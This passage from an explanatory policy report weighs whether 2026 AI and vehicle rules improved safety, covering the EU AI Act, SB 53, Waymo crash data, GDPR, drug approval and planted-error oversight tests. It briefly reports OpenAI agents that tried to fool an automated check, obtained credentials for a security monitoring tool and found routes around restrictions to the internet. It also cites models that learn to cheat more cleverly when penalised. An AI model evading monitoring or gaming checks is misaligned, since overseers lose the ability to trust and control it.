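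Some drivers may therefore have moved to a system that does more of the driving. In March 2026, NHTSA was examining nine crashes in which Tesla's self-driving software had not alerted drivers quickly enough in fog and other poor conditions, according to Newsday. A count of only basic Autopilot crashes would fall as Autopilot disappeared from new cars, even if the same people were crashing with other software.

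A recall of Waymo's driverless taxis also raises doubt about whether a required repair worked. The taxis had been passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after that date. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. The update did not end the problem, but the number of incidents alone doesn't prove that it made no difference, because there may have been more taxis on the road afterwards and more people looking for violations.

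### Laws on frontier models and high-risk AI

The EU has the broadest AI law, the AI Act, which is taking effect in stages. It has banned some uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, it has required companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document them. Suppliers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

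The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A request for information is the mildest of these powers and the natural one to use first. The Commission may find a weak safeguard this way, but actual control increases only if someone fixes it.

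The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. The postponed duties include Article 14, which requires human oversight. Experiments have tested whether people can provide the oversight it requires, but nobody can yet measure the duty's effects, apart from any preparations companies are making.

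California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety for models, so much depends on what each company promises in its framework.

OpenAI and Anthropic published safety frameworks years before SB 53, so the existence of those frameworks is not evidence that the law worked. The law may still make the commitments in them harder to break, because a company can now be penalised for breaking them. But it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could compare the specific commitments in each framework before and after the law, and check whether companies kept them.

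New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Two California bills from 2025 concern the people who check AI systems. As introduced, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state. SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate in their defence if they were sued over harm. A careless certifier would do more damage under such a scheme than if it only issued labels, because its certificate would also weaken an injured person's case against an unsafe developer.

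In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls and an outside auditor. The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies may keep their promises anyway, but outsiders couldn't tell unless the companies published the audit findings.

| Measure | In force in December 2026? | Who can enforce it? | Effect on safety |
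|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes | The European Commission, since August 2026 | Not yet measured |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | No | Mainly national authorities, from December 2027 | Too early to measure |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The state's attorney general | Not yet measured |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | The state, from January 2027 | Too early to measure |
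| White House Accord | Signed, but voluntary | Nobody | Not yet measured |

OpenAI's decisions to pause training and shelve a model are the most visible safety measures of 2026, but they are hard to credit to SB 53 or the AI Act. Neither law automatically requires a pause after an incident, and the company had strong reasons of its own to act after the Hugging Face attack. Fear of future regulation may have contributed, but it is hard to separate from fear of lawsuits or lost customers.

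It would be hard to tell from one year of incidents whether a law was working. Suppose AI companies have six serious incidents in an average year, and a law cuts the average to three. If the incidents are independent, there is about a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer in a year without the law, and about an 8% chance of seeing six or more with it. Real incidents may also cluster, as the attacks by OpenAI's agents did, which would make a single year even less informative. A law that improves reporting can also increase the number of recorded incidents even as the actual number falls.

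### Which incidents in 2026 had to be reported?

Most of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 probably fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. The law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if somebody dies or is injured. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the Anthropic incidents are known to have done harm of this kind.

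The fourth kind is harder to rule out. It covers a frontier model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. In a test designed to measure hacking, OpenAI's agents tried to fool an automated check and obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents posed a catastrophic risk and whether the law excludes this sort of test, so it's unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

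If OpenAI had to report the attack, it had 15 days from discovering the incident. Counting from 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack, the deadline was 4 August. Its public statement did not count as a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to find out whether OpenAI filed one. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual summary, which may show how many reports it received but not necessarily who failed to send one.

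It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack in the EU. The AI Act requires suppliers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. But the Act has exceptions for research before a model reaches the market, and these may cover the prototype behind most of the attack. No public record settles whether OpenAI owed the Commission a report or shows whether it sent one.

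Carmakers have had a clearer reporting duty for longer, but it has not guaranteed prompt reports. An NHTSA order generally required companies to report crashes involving driver-assistance technology within one to five days of learning about them. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because some of its reports had arrived "several months or more" after the crash, according to Money Talks News. Late reports also make safety measures harder to evaluate, since a recall can look successful only because the latest crashes haven't been reported yet.

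### What aviation can teach AI regulators

Flying shows that a heavily regulated industry can become much safer. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that a passenger's risk of death fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. But engines, navigation, weather forecasts and pilot training also improved over that period, so not all of the gain can be credited to regulation.

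Rules aimed at one kind of accident provide better evidence. Since the mid-1970s, the US has required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. These crashes became much rarer among US airlines afterwards. The device can't prevent accidents with other causes, such as engine failure, so those accidents offer a rough comparison. Early versions gave many false warnings, which some crews learned to ignore, and engineers had to improve the device. The companies that now require staff to respond to alerts about AI agents may have to improve those alerts too.

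Aviation regulators can make such comparisons because they have good records. They know roughly how many flights take place, investigators independent of the airline examine serious accidents, and recorders preserve what the aircraft and its crew did. Since 1976, NASA has also run a confidential system through which pilots and other staff in the US can report mistakes, with some protection from penalties. AI regulators could copy most of this. They would need a count of the tasks agents carry out, logs that agents cannot alter, and investigators who can choose which period to examine, which METR could not do at OpenAI.

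Some of aviation's success will be harder to repeat with AI. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, so lessons from one accident apply to thousands of later flights, while an AI company may replace a model within months. OpenAI's agents also looked for ways around their restrictions, which aircraft don't do. A crash is hard to hide and drives customers away from the airline, whereas an AI agent may harm outsiders who don't know whose agent it was.

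Even aviation regulators can approve a dangerous product. US regulators had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The pilots could cut power to the motor that moved the tail, but Boeing had left the software out of their manuals before the first crash. They had a way to intervene but not enough information and time to use it. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide and required changes before it flew again. AI regulators have much less practice at withdrawing products and requiring fixes.

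### Untested is different from failed

A rule without a proven benefit has not necessarily failed. Suppose someone thinks a rule has a 50% chance of working. A careful study would find an improvement 80% of the time if the rule works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Finding no improvement would lower the chance that the rule works to 20%, but if nobody does the study, the chance stays at 50%.

By this standard, Local Law 144 has failed on disclosure and enforcement, since researchers and state auditors looked for both and found little of either. Its effect on discrimination remains untested. The evidence against the Autopilot update is weaker. The update did not change when the warnings began with the camera covered, and it did not prevent every crash, but without the mileage figures nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can say whether it prevented some. There is almost no evidence on SB 53,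 the Commission's new powers or the White House Accord, and there could be none on the high-risk duties or the RAISE Act. Supporters and critics of these rules are therefore mostly relying on what they believed before the rules existed.

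## When does a rule hold back useful AI without making it safer?

A rule holds back useful AI when it delays a system or makes it more expensive or harder to use, and doesn't prevent enough harm to make up for this. Requiring a person in every driverless taxi looks like such a rule, at least for Waymo, whose cars crash much less often than human drivers. The evidence on older rules for apps and drugs is less settled, partly because researchers can count missing products more easily than injuries that never happened. Nobody has yet measured what the main duties of the EU's AI Act cost.

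### What a use of AI is worth

Let *Q* be the number of times people use an AI system in a year, *b* the average benefit of each use, *h* the average harm and *C* the yearly cost of complying with a rule. The system's yearly value is then

*Q*(*b* − *h*) − *C*.

Suppose people use a system 1,000,000 times a year, and each use brings $10 of benefit and $2 of harm. Without a rule, the system's net value is 1,000,000 × ($10 − $2), or $8 million a year.

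A new rule then costs the provider $0.5 million a year. The provider raises its price, and uses fall to 900,000. To match the original $8.0 million, those uses must be worth $8.5 million before the compliance cost, or about $9.44 each. The rule therefore has a net benefit only if it cuts harm below about $0.56 per use, a reduction of at least 72%.

If the rule only reassures people, as the stop button did at the invoice company, uses rise to 1,100,000 and each does as much harm as before.

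| | Uses | Harm per use | Compliance cost | Total harm | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000,000 | $2 | None | $2.0m | $8.0m |
| Rule deters users and halves harm per use | 900,000 | $1 | $0.5m | $0.9m | $7.6m |
| Rule only reassures | 1,100,000 | $2 | $0.5m | $2.2m | $8.3m |
| Rule reassures and halves harm per use | 1,100,000 | $1 | $0.5m | $1.1m | $9.4m |

Under the formula, the rule that only reassures scores higher than the rule that cuts total harm by more than half. This is a reason to be careful with the formula, which treats a dollar of benefit to a user as equal to a dollar of harm to a bystander. If bystanders bear all the harm, the rule that only reassures leaves them $0.2 million worse off.

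A rule's value also depends on which uses it adds or removes. If the 100,000 lost uses were worth only $3 each, the rule would just need to cut harm to about $1.33 per use to be worthwhile. If the 100,000 extra uses were worth only $1 each, the reassuring rule would reduce the system's value to $7.4 million by persuading people to use AI for tasks where it does more harm than good.

### How a rule can cost more than it saves

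Some compliance costs are about the same for every provider, regardless of size. If a rule costs each provider $200,000 a year, a provider with 2,000,000 uses a year pays 10 cents per use. One with 20,000 uses pays $10 per use, which equals the whole benefit of each use, so it will probably close even if its system is safer. The large provider may then gain from the rule by taking over its rival's customers.

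Delay is another cost. If a system is worth $8 million a year, a review that delays it by three months loses $2 million. If the review permanently cuts harm from $2 to $1.50 per use, and the system is used a million times a year, the review saves $0.5 million a year. It would take four years to make up the loss, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

A rule can also cover the wrong systems, or leave out some that may do just as much harm, as New York City's hiring law does. A provider may comply only on paper, which raises *C* but leaves *h* the same.

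Finally, people who lose access to an AI system usually still need what it did for them. Suppose a translation tool makes a serious error in 2% of medical appointments. A rule leads a hospital to drop it, and doctors rely on patients' relatives to translate instead, who make serious errors in 5%. Harm from AI falls to zero, but patients are worse off. Anyone using the formula should therefore compare an AI system with what people would use instead.

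### Rare, very large harms

The formula works best when harms are small and frequent enough to count. Suppose the system in the example also has a yearly chance of doing $1 billion of damage. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $1 million a year and the system is still worth $7.0 million. If it is 1 in 100, the expected damage is $10 million and the system's value is −$2.0 million, so banning it would be better than leaving it alone.

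Experience would hardly help to tell these cases apart, because the probability of ten years without a disaster is 99% at the lower risk and 90% at the higher one. A company that caused $1 billion of damage might go bankrupt before paying for it, so it has less reason to be careful than the formula implies. Some harms, particularly irreversible ones, have no sensible price.

A rule against disasters can look useless for years and still be worth having. But the same argument could excuse a rule that does nothing, so supporters of a rule need other evidence, such as tests or near misses, that the rule makes a disaster less likely.

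### Did the EU's data protection law destroy useful apps?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, and authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue, whichever is higher.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. The paper estimates that the GDPR would reduce the value users get from apps by 32% in the long run.

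The apps that disappeared account for little of this loss, since together they had only about 3.3% of the market. Most of it comes from apps that developers never launched. If nobody can predict which apps will succeed, halving launches halves successes. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, which roughly fits this prediction. But the 32% figure also depends on a model of how easily users can replace one app with another, and the researchers had to use the number of user ratings as a stand-in for how much people used each app.

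Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps*, reply that Google itself removed many of the missing apps. Google had begun removing large numbers of outdated and low-quality apps, and its store had already lost about half a million apps by the end of April 2018, before the GDPR applied. The number of apps in Apple's store did not fall in the same way.

Janßen and colleagues looked for a comparison group that the GDPR had not affected but could not find one. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. For developers in six countries outside the EU, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The researchers think the GDPR affected developers everywhere. But the figures fit Google's purge of outdated apps at least as well, since Google would have removed those apps wherever their developers lived.

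The purge is a weaker explanation for the fall in launches, because quarterly launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. In a survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in 11 said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed, and one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. So the law probably did prevent some launches. The survey can't show whether the law halved launches, especially as the survey missed developers who had already left the business.

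In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found limited change, after the law took effect, in how many contained software that let other companies track users. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps asking for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location, fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of this drop continued an earlier trend.

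Some of the lost apps may have been ones the law was meant to discourage. Among apps operating just before it took effect, 29.7% of those that asked for sensitive permissions disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the rest. It would therefore be a mistake to count every lost app as a harm, although an intrusive app can also be useful.

The wider research on the GDPR has also mostly documented harms to companies, along with some real gains in privacy, according to Johnson's (2023) review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*. He also describes how hard it is to find a comparison group and to measure what consumers gained. Consumers' gains are harder to measure than companies' losses, which appear in sales and investment figures, because there is no record of data misuse that didn't happen.

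### Drug approval and the harm that never happened

Economists have argued over a similar trade-off in medicine for half a century. Since 1962, US law has required companies to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe before selling it. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs with new active ingredients fell from about 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing out on effective drugs than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

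The fall could have had other causes, such as the easier discoveries having already been made. Economists later compared the United States with Britain and found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, but more in the United States. This suggests that the US rules caused some, but not all, of the slowdown.

Peltzman compared the benefits of new drugs with money wasted on useless ones, so his result is less informative about injuries. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries from the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Few of them were American, because a US official had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. Until doctors discovered the birth defects, her delay would have seemed to keep a useful drug from patients without making them safer.

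Thalidomide is stronger evidence for the safety review that the United States already had than for the proof-of-effectiveness requirement that Peltzman studied. Slow approval can also lead to deaths. Regulators approved Covid-19 vaccines unusually quickly in 2020, and a normal timetable would have left many people unprotected for longer. An approval rule for AI would also risk either letting harmful systems through or delaying useful ones, and its supporters and critics could each cite cases in their favor.

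### Should driverless taxis have a human monitor?

In October 2026, Minneapolis nearly became the first US city to require a person in every driverless taxi. The city council passed the ordinance seven to six. FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles* reports that this person would have needed a driving licence and immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports that Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the day after it passed and that the council failed to override him.

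Supporters of the ordinance mainly argued that a driverless car has nobody to step in during an emergency, as FOX 9's *Waymo in Minneapolis* reports, and that the ordinance would protect jobs. Mass Transit's *There’s one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors* reports that Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, wanted to protect the livelihoods of nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers. In CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*, she says the ordinance is about both public safety and jobs.

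Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban" (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Mass Transit's *St. Paul seeks study of autonomous vehicles like Waymo* points out that a monitor would remove most of the savings from not having a driver. It also reports that some women have had bad experiences with male drivers and would feel safer in a car with no driver. Minneapolis Mayor Frey argued that driverless cars could also help disabled people, and that the ordinance ignored practical questions such as emergency response, traffic enforcement and insurance (FOX 9, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026).

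A city may reasonably decide to protect jobs, and a monitor's wage is income for the monitor as well as a cost to the company. But a rule that protects jobs doesn't necessarily prevent crashes, and crash records are only useful for testing whether it does.

### How often do Waymo's cars crash?

The most useful comparison comes from IIHS, a road safety institute funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of crashes involving driverless cars and picked out the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways.

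Waymo's own researchers worked on two other comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises work by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance-claims analysis by Di Lillo and colleagues from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo also publishes figures on its website.

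| Who made the comparison | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers, per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues (IIHS) | 50 million | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues (Waymo) | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer injury crashes |
| Di Lillo and colleagues (Swiss Re and Waymo) | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
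| Waymo (website) | Over 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injuries |

The IIHS study deserves the most weight because Waymo did not write it, though it relies on Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a human driver would probably have reported, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in crash rate is 60% to 75%.

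Waymo's advantage varied by city. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though that figure is based on just two Waymo crashes. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which reduces the number of people who could be hurt.

No Waymo car in the study had a fatal crash, but this is weak evidence that they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so they would have a one in three chance of having none.

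Waymo's cars have also had an easier job in some respects. Quartz (2026) reports that they drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The four cities in the IIHS study have much milder winters than Minneapolis. The results also don't apply to other companies. Cruise and Zoox, which have also run driverless cars, have not published the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

If the figures held in Minneapolis, a rule that moved 10 million miles of travel from Waymo to ordinary drivers would add about 28 crashes. The true number could be smaller, because professional drivers may be safer than average. Cheap driverless taxis could also put more cars on the road, and the extra traffic would offset some of their safety advantage.

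### What could a person in the car do?

A human monitor would have had little chance of preventing most of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in five and possibly in another five. Somebody or something else was mainly responsible for the other 54, and the Waymo car had stopped before the impact in 28 of the 64. An alert monitor might have avoided some crashes that another driver caused, but could have done little about being hit from behind while waiting at a red light.

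At an average speed of 15 miles per hour, driving 50 million miles would take about 3.3 million hours. Paying monitors $16 an hour for that time would cost about $53 million. If they prevented half of the ten crashes to which Waymo's cars contributed or may have contributed, the cost would be nearly $11 million per crash prevented. Most of the 64 crashes injured nobody.

Monitors might not prevent even half of those ten crashes. A full-time monitor covering 30,000 miles a year would encounter one of them about every 167 years, though near misses would be more frequent. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that supervising partly automated cars is monotonous and can lead to attention fatigue. A monitor may also cause crashes by taking over when the car was right, as other overseers add errors by overruling correct decisions.

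The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had an operator behind the wheel, but she was looking at her phone shortly before the crash. The case shows that putting a person at the controls is not enough to ensure effective oversight, although it doesn't show how often monitors fail.

The best evidence would be a comparison of Waymo's crash rates with and without human supervision. Of Waymo's 89 crashes that people would probably have reported, 25 happened with supervision. But Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless trips, so nobody outside the company can calculate the supervised rate. A comparison would also need similar roads, since companies use supervised cars to test new places and software.

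The case for monitors is stronger outside crashes. In July 2026, the regulator NHTSA told developers it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Some had blocked ambulances. A person in the driver's seat could move the car at once.

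From July 2028, California will instead set rules for remote drivers and require technicians who can go to a stranded car. One technician can serve many cars, so this should cost much less than a monitor in each car. It may work less well when many cars fail together. During a 2025 power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars blocked streets because the traffic lights were off, and a few technicians could not have reached them all quickly.

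### Driverless trucks

Several states considered similar rules for commercial vehicles in 2026. A Florida bill would require a licensed operator in every autonomous truck, and a New York bill would require one in autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds (Land Line, *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights*). In Iowa, a lobbyist for the Teamsters union argued that the technology "just isn’t there yet", while a carmakers' lobbyist wanted to leave the rules to the federal government (Iowa Public Radio, *Self-driving cars would need a human in the vehicle*, 2026).

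Waymo's results are a poor guide to the safety of driverless trucks. The IIHS study excluded motorways, where long-distance trucks do much of their driving, and a heavy truck can do far more damage than a taxi. A human operator may be worth the cost while a company builds a record on those roads, particularly if the company has to publish its mileage with and without an operator.

A 2024 Kentucky law required a person on board any automated truck weighing more than 62,000 pounds until July 2026. The end date was fixed regardless of a truck's safety record, so the requirement could end too early for a dangerous system or too late for a safe one.

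### What does the AI Act cost?

Any figure for the full cost of complying with the AI Act's high-risk duties is still a forecast, because the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 or later. Companies have already spent money preparing, but much of the cost will come once they have to run the required checks and keep records.

In 2021, the European Commission forecast that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5% to 9% of the price. The forecast may be too low, because the Commission was defending its own proposal and lawmakers had not yet settled the final text. Companies that oppose the law have an incentive to overstate their costs when a trade association asks what they expect to pay.

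Costs may also vary widely around the average. A company that sells the same system to 100 customers can spread the cost of one assessment across all of them, while a company that builds a system for one hospital can't. To measure the cost properly, researchers would need companies' records of staff time and fees, and would have to subtract what the companies would have spent on testing anyway.

Delayed products are easier to count, but their causes are hard to establish. Apple withheld its main AI features from iPhones in the EU until spring 2025 and blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish data protection regulator objected to Meta's use of people's posts for training, and released a limited version in March 2025. Neither company blamed the AI Act. A company might also blame a regulator for a product that wasn't ready.

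A better test would compare the delay between an AI product's launch in the United States and its release in Europe, before and after each duty begins. If the delay grew only for products the duty covers, the law would probably be the cause. Researchers would still have to find out whether the delay made the products safer.

### When rules help people adopt AI

Rules can also increase the use of AI. In the earlier table, the rule that reassured people and halved harm per use produced the highest value, $9.4 million. Such a rule is plausible where buyers can't judge safety. A hospital may refuse to buy any diagnostic tool if it can't tell the good ones from the bad, so a reliable test would help the makers of good tools as well as patients.

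A serious accident can also destroy demand. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped its driverless operations that month. Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and Uber's fatal one were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the companies' programmes. A rule that prevented either crash might have cost the company involved less than the crash did.

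Some rules give companies permission they would otherwise lack. Two Missouri bills would allow fully driverless vehicles that meet safety, insurance and certification requirements, and would stop cities from banning them. Companies can plan more easily for one demanding rule than for a different rule in every city. Minneapolis mayor Jacob Frey wanted to legalise and regulate driverless taxis in his city.

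Rogelberg cites a Pew poll in which 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. A rule requiring a monitor might reassure some of them, although the higher fare would put off others.

The evidence that rules increase adoption is still limited. Labels raise the trust people report in hypothetical AI systems, but this doesn't show that a law raises sales of real ones. If a rule did increase use, its supporters would also need to show that the systems were safe enough to justify the increase.

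### The 2026 argument over pace

Some people see slower AI development as a benefit. The incidents and pauses at AI companies in 2026 led to active debate about whether to slow the most capable models.

People who want to slow AI development argue that companies are making AI more capable faster than they are learning to control it. If so, actual control will fall even at a company that works hard on safety. They want rules that apply to every company because one that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. They also point out that a company can release a delayed model later but may be unable to undo a disaster.

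Their opponents reply that delay also harms people, such as those who crash while safer cars await approval or who die before a new drug arrives. Careful companies may obey a rule that slows development while careless ones, or companies in other countries, ignore it. Waiting also doesn't make a model safer unless somebody uses the time to improve it. The largest companies may welcome rules that are expensive to follow because they keep smaller rivals out.

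Much of this disagreement is about probabilities that nobody can measure. Postponing the system in the first example by a year would cost $8 million. If the disaster it might cause would do $1 billion of damage, the delay is worth it only if it lowers the chance of that disaster by at least 0.8 percentage points. For a frontier model, the benefits and the possible damage are both far larger, and people's estimates of the risk can differ by much more than 0.8 points.

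During its September pause, OpenAI took 11 days to find and fix several faults that had let agents reach the internet. This is a little evidence for pausing when staff have specific safeguards to test and repair. It is much weaker evidence for slowing the whole industry for years, since nobody knows how many more faults the extra time would uncover.

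## How can a rule be designed and tested so that it improves actual control?

A rule is more likely to raise actual control (A) if it requires an organisation to demonstrate, under conditions close to real work, that its people can catch errors and stop the system. Such a rule costs more to enforce than one that requires a stop button, and companies can game the demonstration unless somebody else designs it. There is little evidence yet on how well such rules work as law, so lawmakers should test the rules as well.

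### Requiring a feature or requiring a result

A feature rule requires an organisation to have something, such as a named overseer, a stop button or a document. A result rule requires it to show that it can do something. For the invoice company described earlier, a lawmaker might write them like this:

| Subject | Feature rule | Result rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Name a trained person who can reject payments | Overseers catch at least 70% of planted errors and wrongly reject at most 2% of correct payments |
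| Stop button | Install one | Staff stop every copy of the agent within 15 minutes in an unannounced drill |
| Document | Write an emergency plan | Staff following the plan can pay urgent bills without the agent for a day |

Features are easier to check than results. An inspector can confirm in five minutes that a stop button exists, and a second inspector will agree. To check whether people can actually use the button to stop the system, the inspector needs them to run a drill, and the company may dispute whether the drill was fair.

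Rules that require a specific feature make sense when good evidence links the feature to the result, as with the device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. They may also be the only option for disasters that nobody could safely stage as a test. Some features are needed to measure results at all. For example, without logs that agents can't alter, nobody can tell exactly when an agent stopped.

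The main weakness of feature rules is that companies can comply only on paper. Result rules make that harder, but a company may still find ways to raise its score without improving control. Suppose overseers catch 60% of errors on average and must catch 70 out of 100 to pass a test. They have about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the company can take the test 20 times and submit its best score, the chance rises to about 40%, so the regulator has to count every attempt. AI training has a similar problem. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) describe how models trained to get high scores sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

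While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine recommended adding a result rule to it. Developers of high-risk systems would have had to run randomised controlled trials to test whether overseers could use good advice and correct bad advice. If overseers could not prevent a system's biases, the system would have been banned in that form. The article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. Article 14 of the Act does not require such trials, although Green's institutional oversight would require similar evidence.

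### A planted-error test, step by step

A planted-error test measures oversight during ordinary work. Airport security already uses a version of it, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. At the invoice company, a test could work like this:

1. Choose realistic errors. An outside tester studies the agent's past mistakes, such as duplicate invoices and payments to the wrong bank account, and writes 100 new ones of the same kinds. Experienced clerks who are not taking part confirm that a careful reviewer could spot each one.
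2. Insert the errors without warning. Staff know that tests happen, but not when. The tester adds about one planted error to every 100 payments, so that errors stay rare, and a hidden block stops any planted payment that a clerk approves.
3. Record the results. The tester notes whether the clerk catches each error, how long she takes to stop the payment and how often clerks reject correct payments. Someone independent checks the rejected payments, because the agent will have made some real errors too.
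4. Publish the results, including the number of errors planted and the scores from any earlier attempts.

Tests should measure separately how much time the operator has to act, because a warning can come too late. According to The Parliament Magazine, the Uber test car mentioned earlier alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether an alert arrived.

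### What 60 out of 100 means

Suppose the clerks catch 60 of the 100 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 50% to 69%. If the law requires 70%, they have not met it, and chance is an unlikely explanation, because clerks whose true rate was 70% would catch 60 or fewer only about 2% of the time.

Scores closer to 70 are harder to interpret. With 100 planted errors, a score of 61 or lower puts the whole interval below 70%, and a score of 79 or higher puts it all above. Scores in between don't establish whether the true rate is above or below 70%, so the law has to say whether they pass. If clerks need 79 to pass, a team that really catches 75% of errors will pass about 20% of the time. With 400 planted errors, the equivalent pass mark is 298, or 74.5%, and the same team will pass about 60% of the time.

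These intervals assume that the results are independent. If five clerks each review 20 of the errors, one tired clerk can account for many of the misses. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same clerk, 100 errors are about as informative as 35 independent ones. The interval for a score of 60 then runs from roughly 43% to 75%. That score still misses the required 70%, but it no longer rules out a true rate of 70%. Testers can reduce this problem by spreading the errors among more clerks.

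A team could also pass a test of error detection and still do harm by rejecting correct payments. Suppose the agent gets 2% of payments wrong, and the clerks catch 60% of its errors but also reject 3% of its correct payments. In 10,000 payments, they stop 120 of the 200 bad ones and block 294 good ones. Their oversight is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about two and a half times as much harm as a blocked payment. This is plausible for invoices, since the company can still pay a blocked bill later.

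Telling clerks the date in advance would spoil the test. If managers announce that it will take place in the first week of March, clerks can check everything twice that week, and their score will be poor evidence of how carefully they check during the rest of the year.

Unrealistic planted errors are harder to notice in the test results. Suppose 50 of 100 planted errors are absurd, such as a $9 million bill for printer paper. If the clerks catch all of those but only 10 of the 50 realistic ones, they still score 60 out of 100, but they would catch only about 20% of the errors the agent makes. This is a good reason not to let the company choose the errors.

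### California's kill switch proposals

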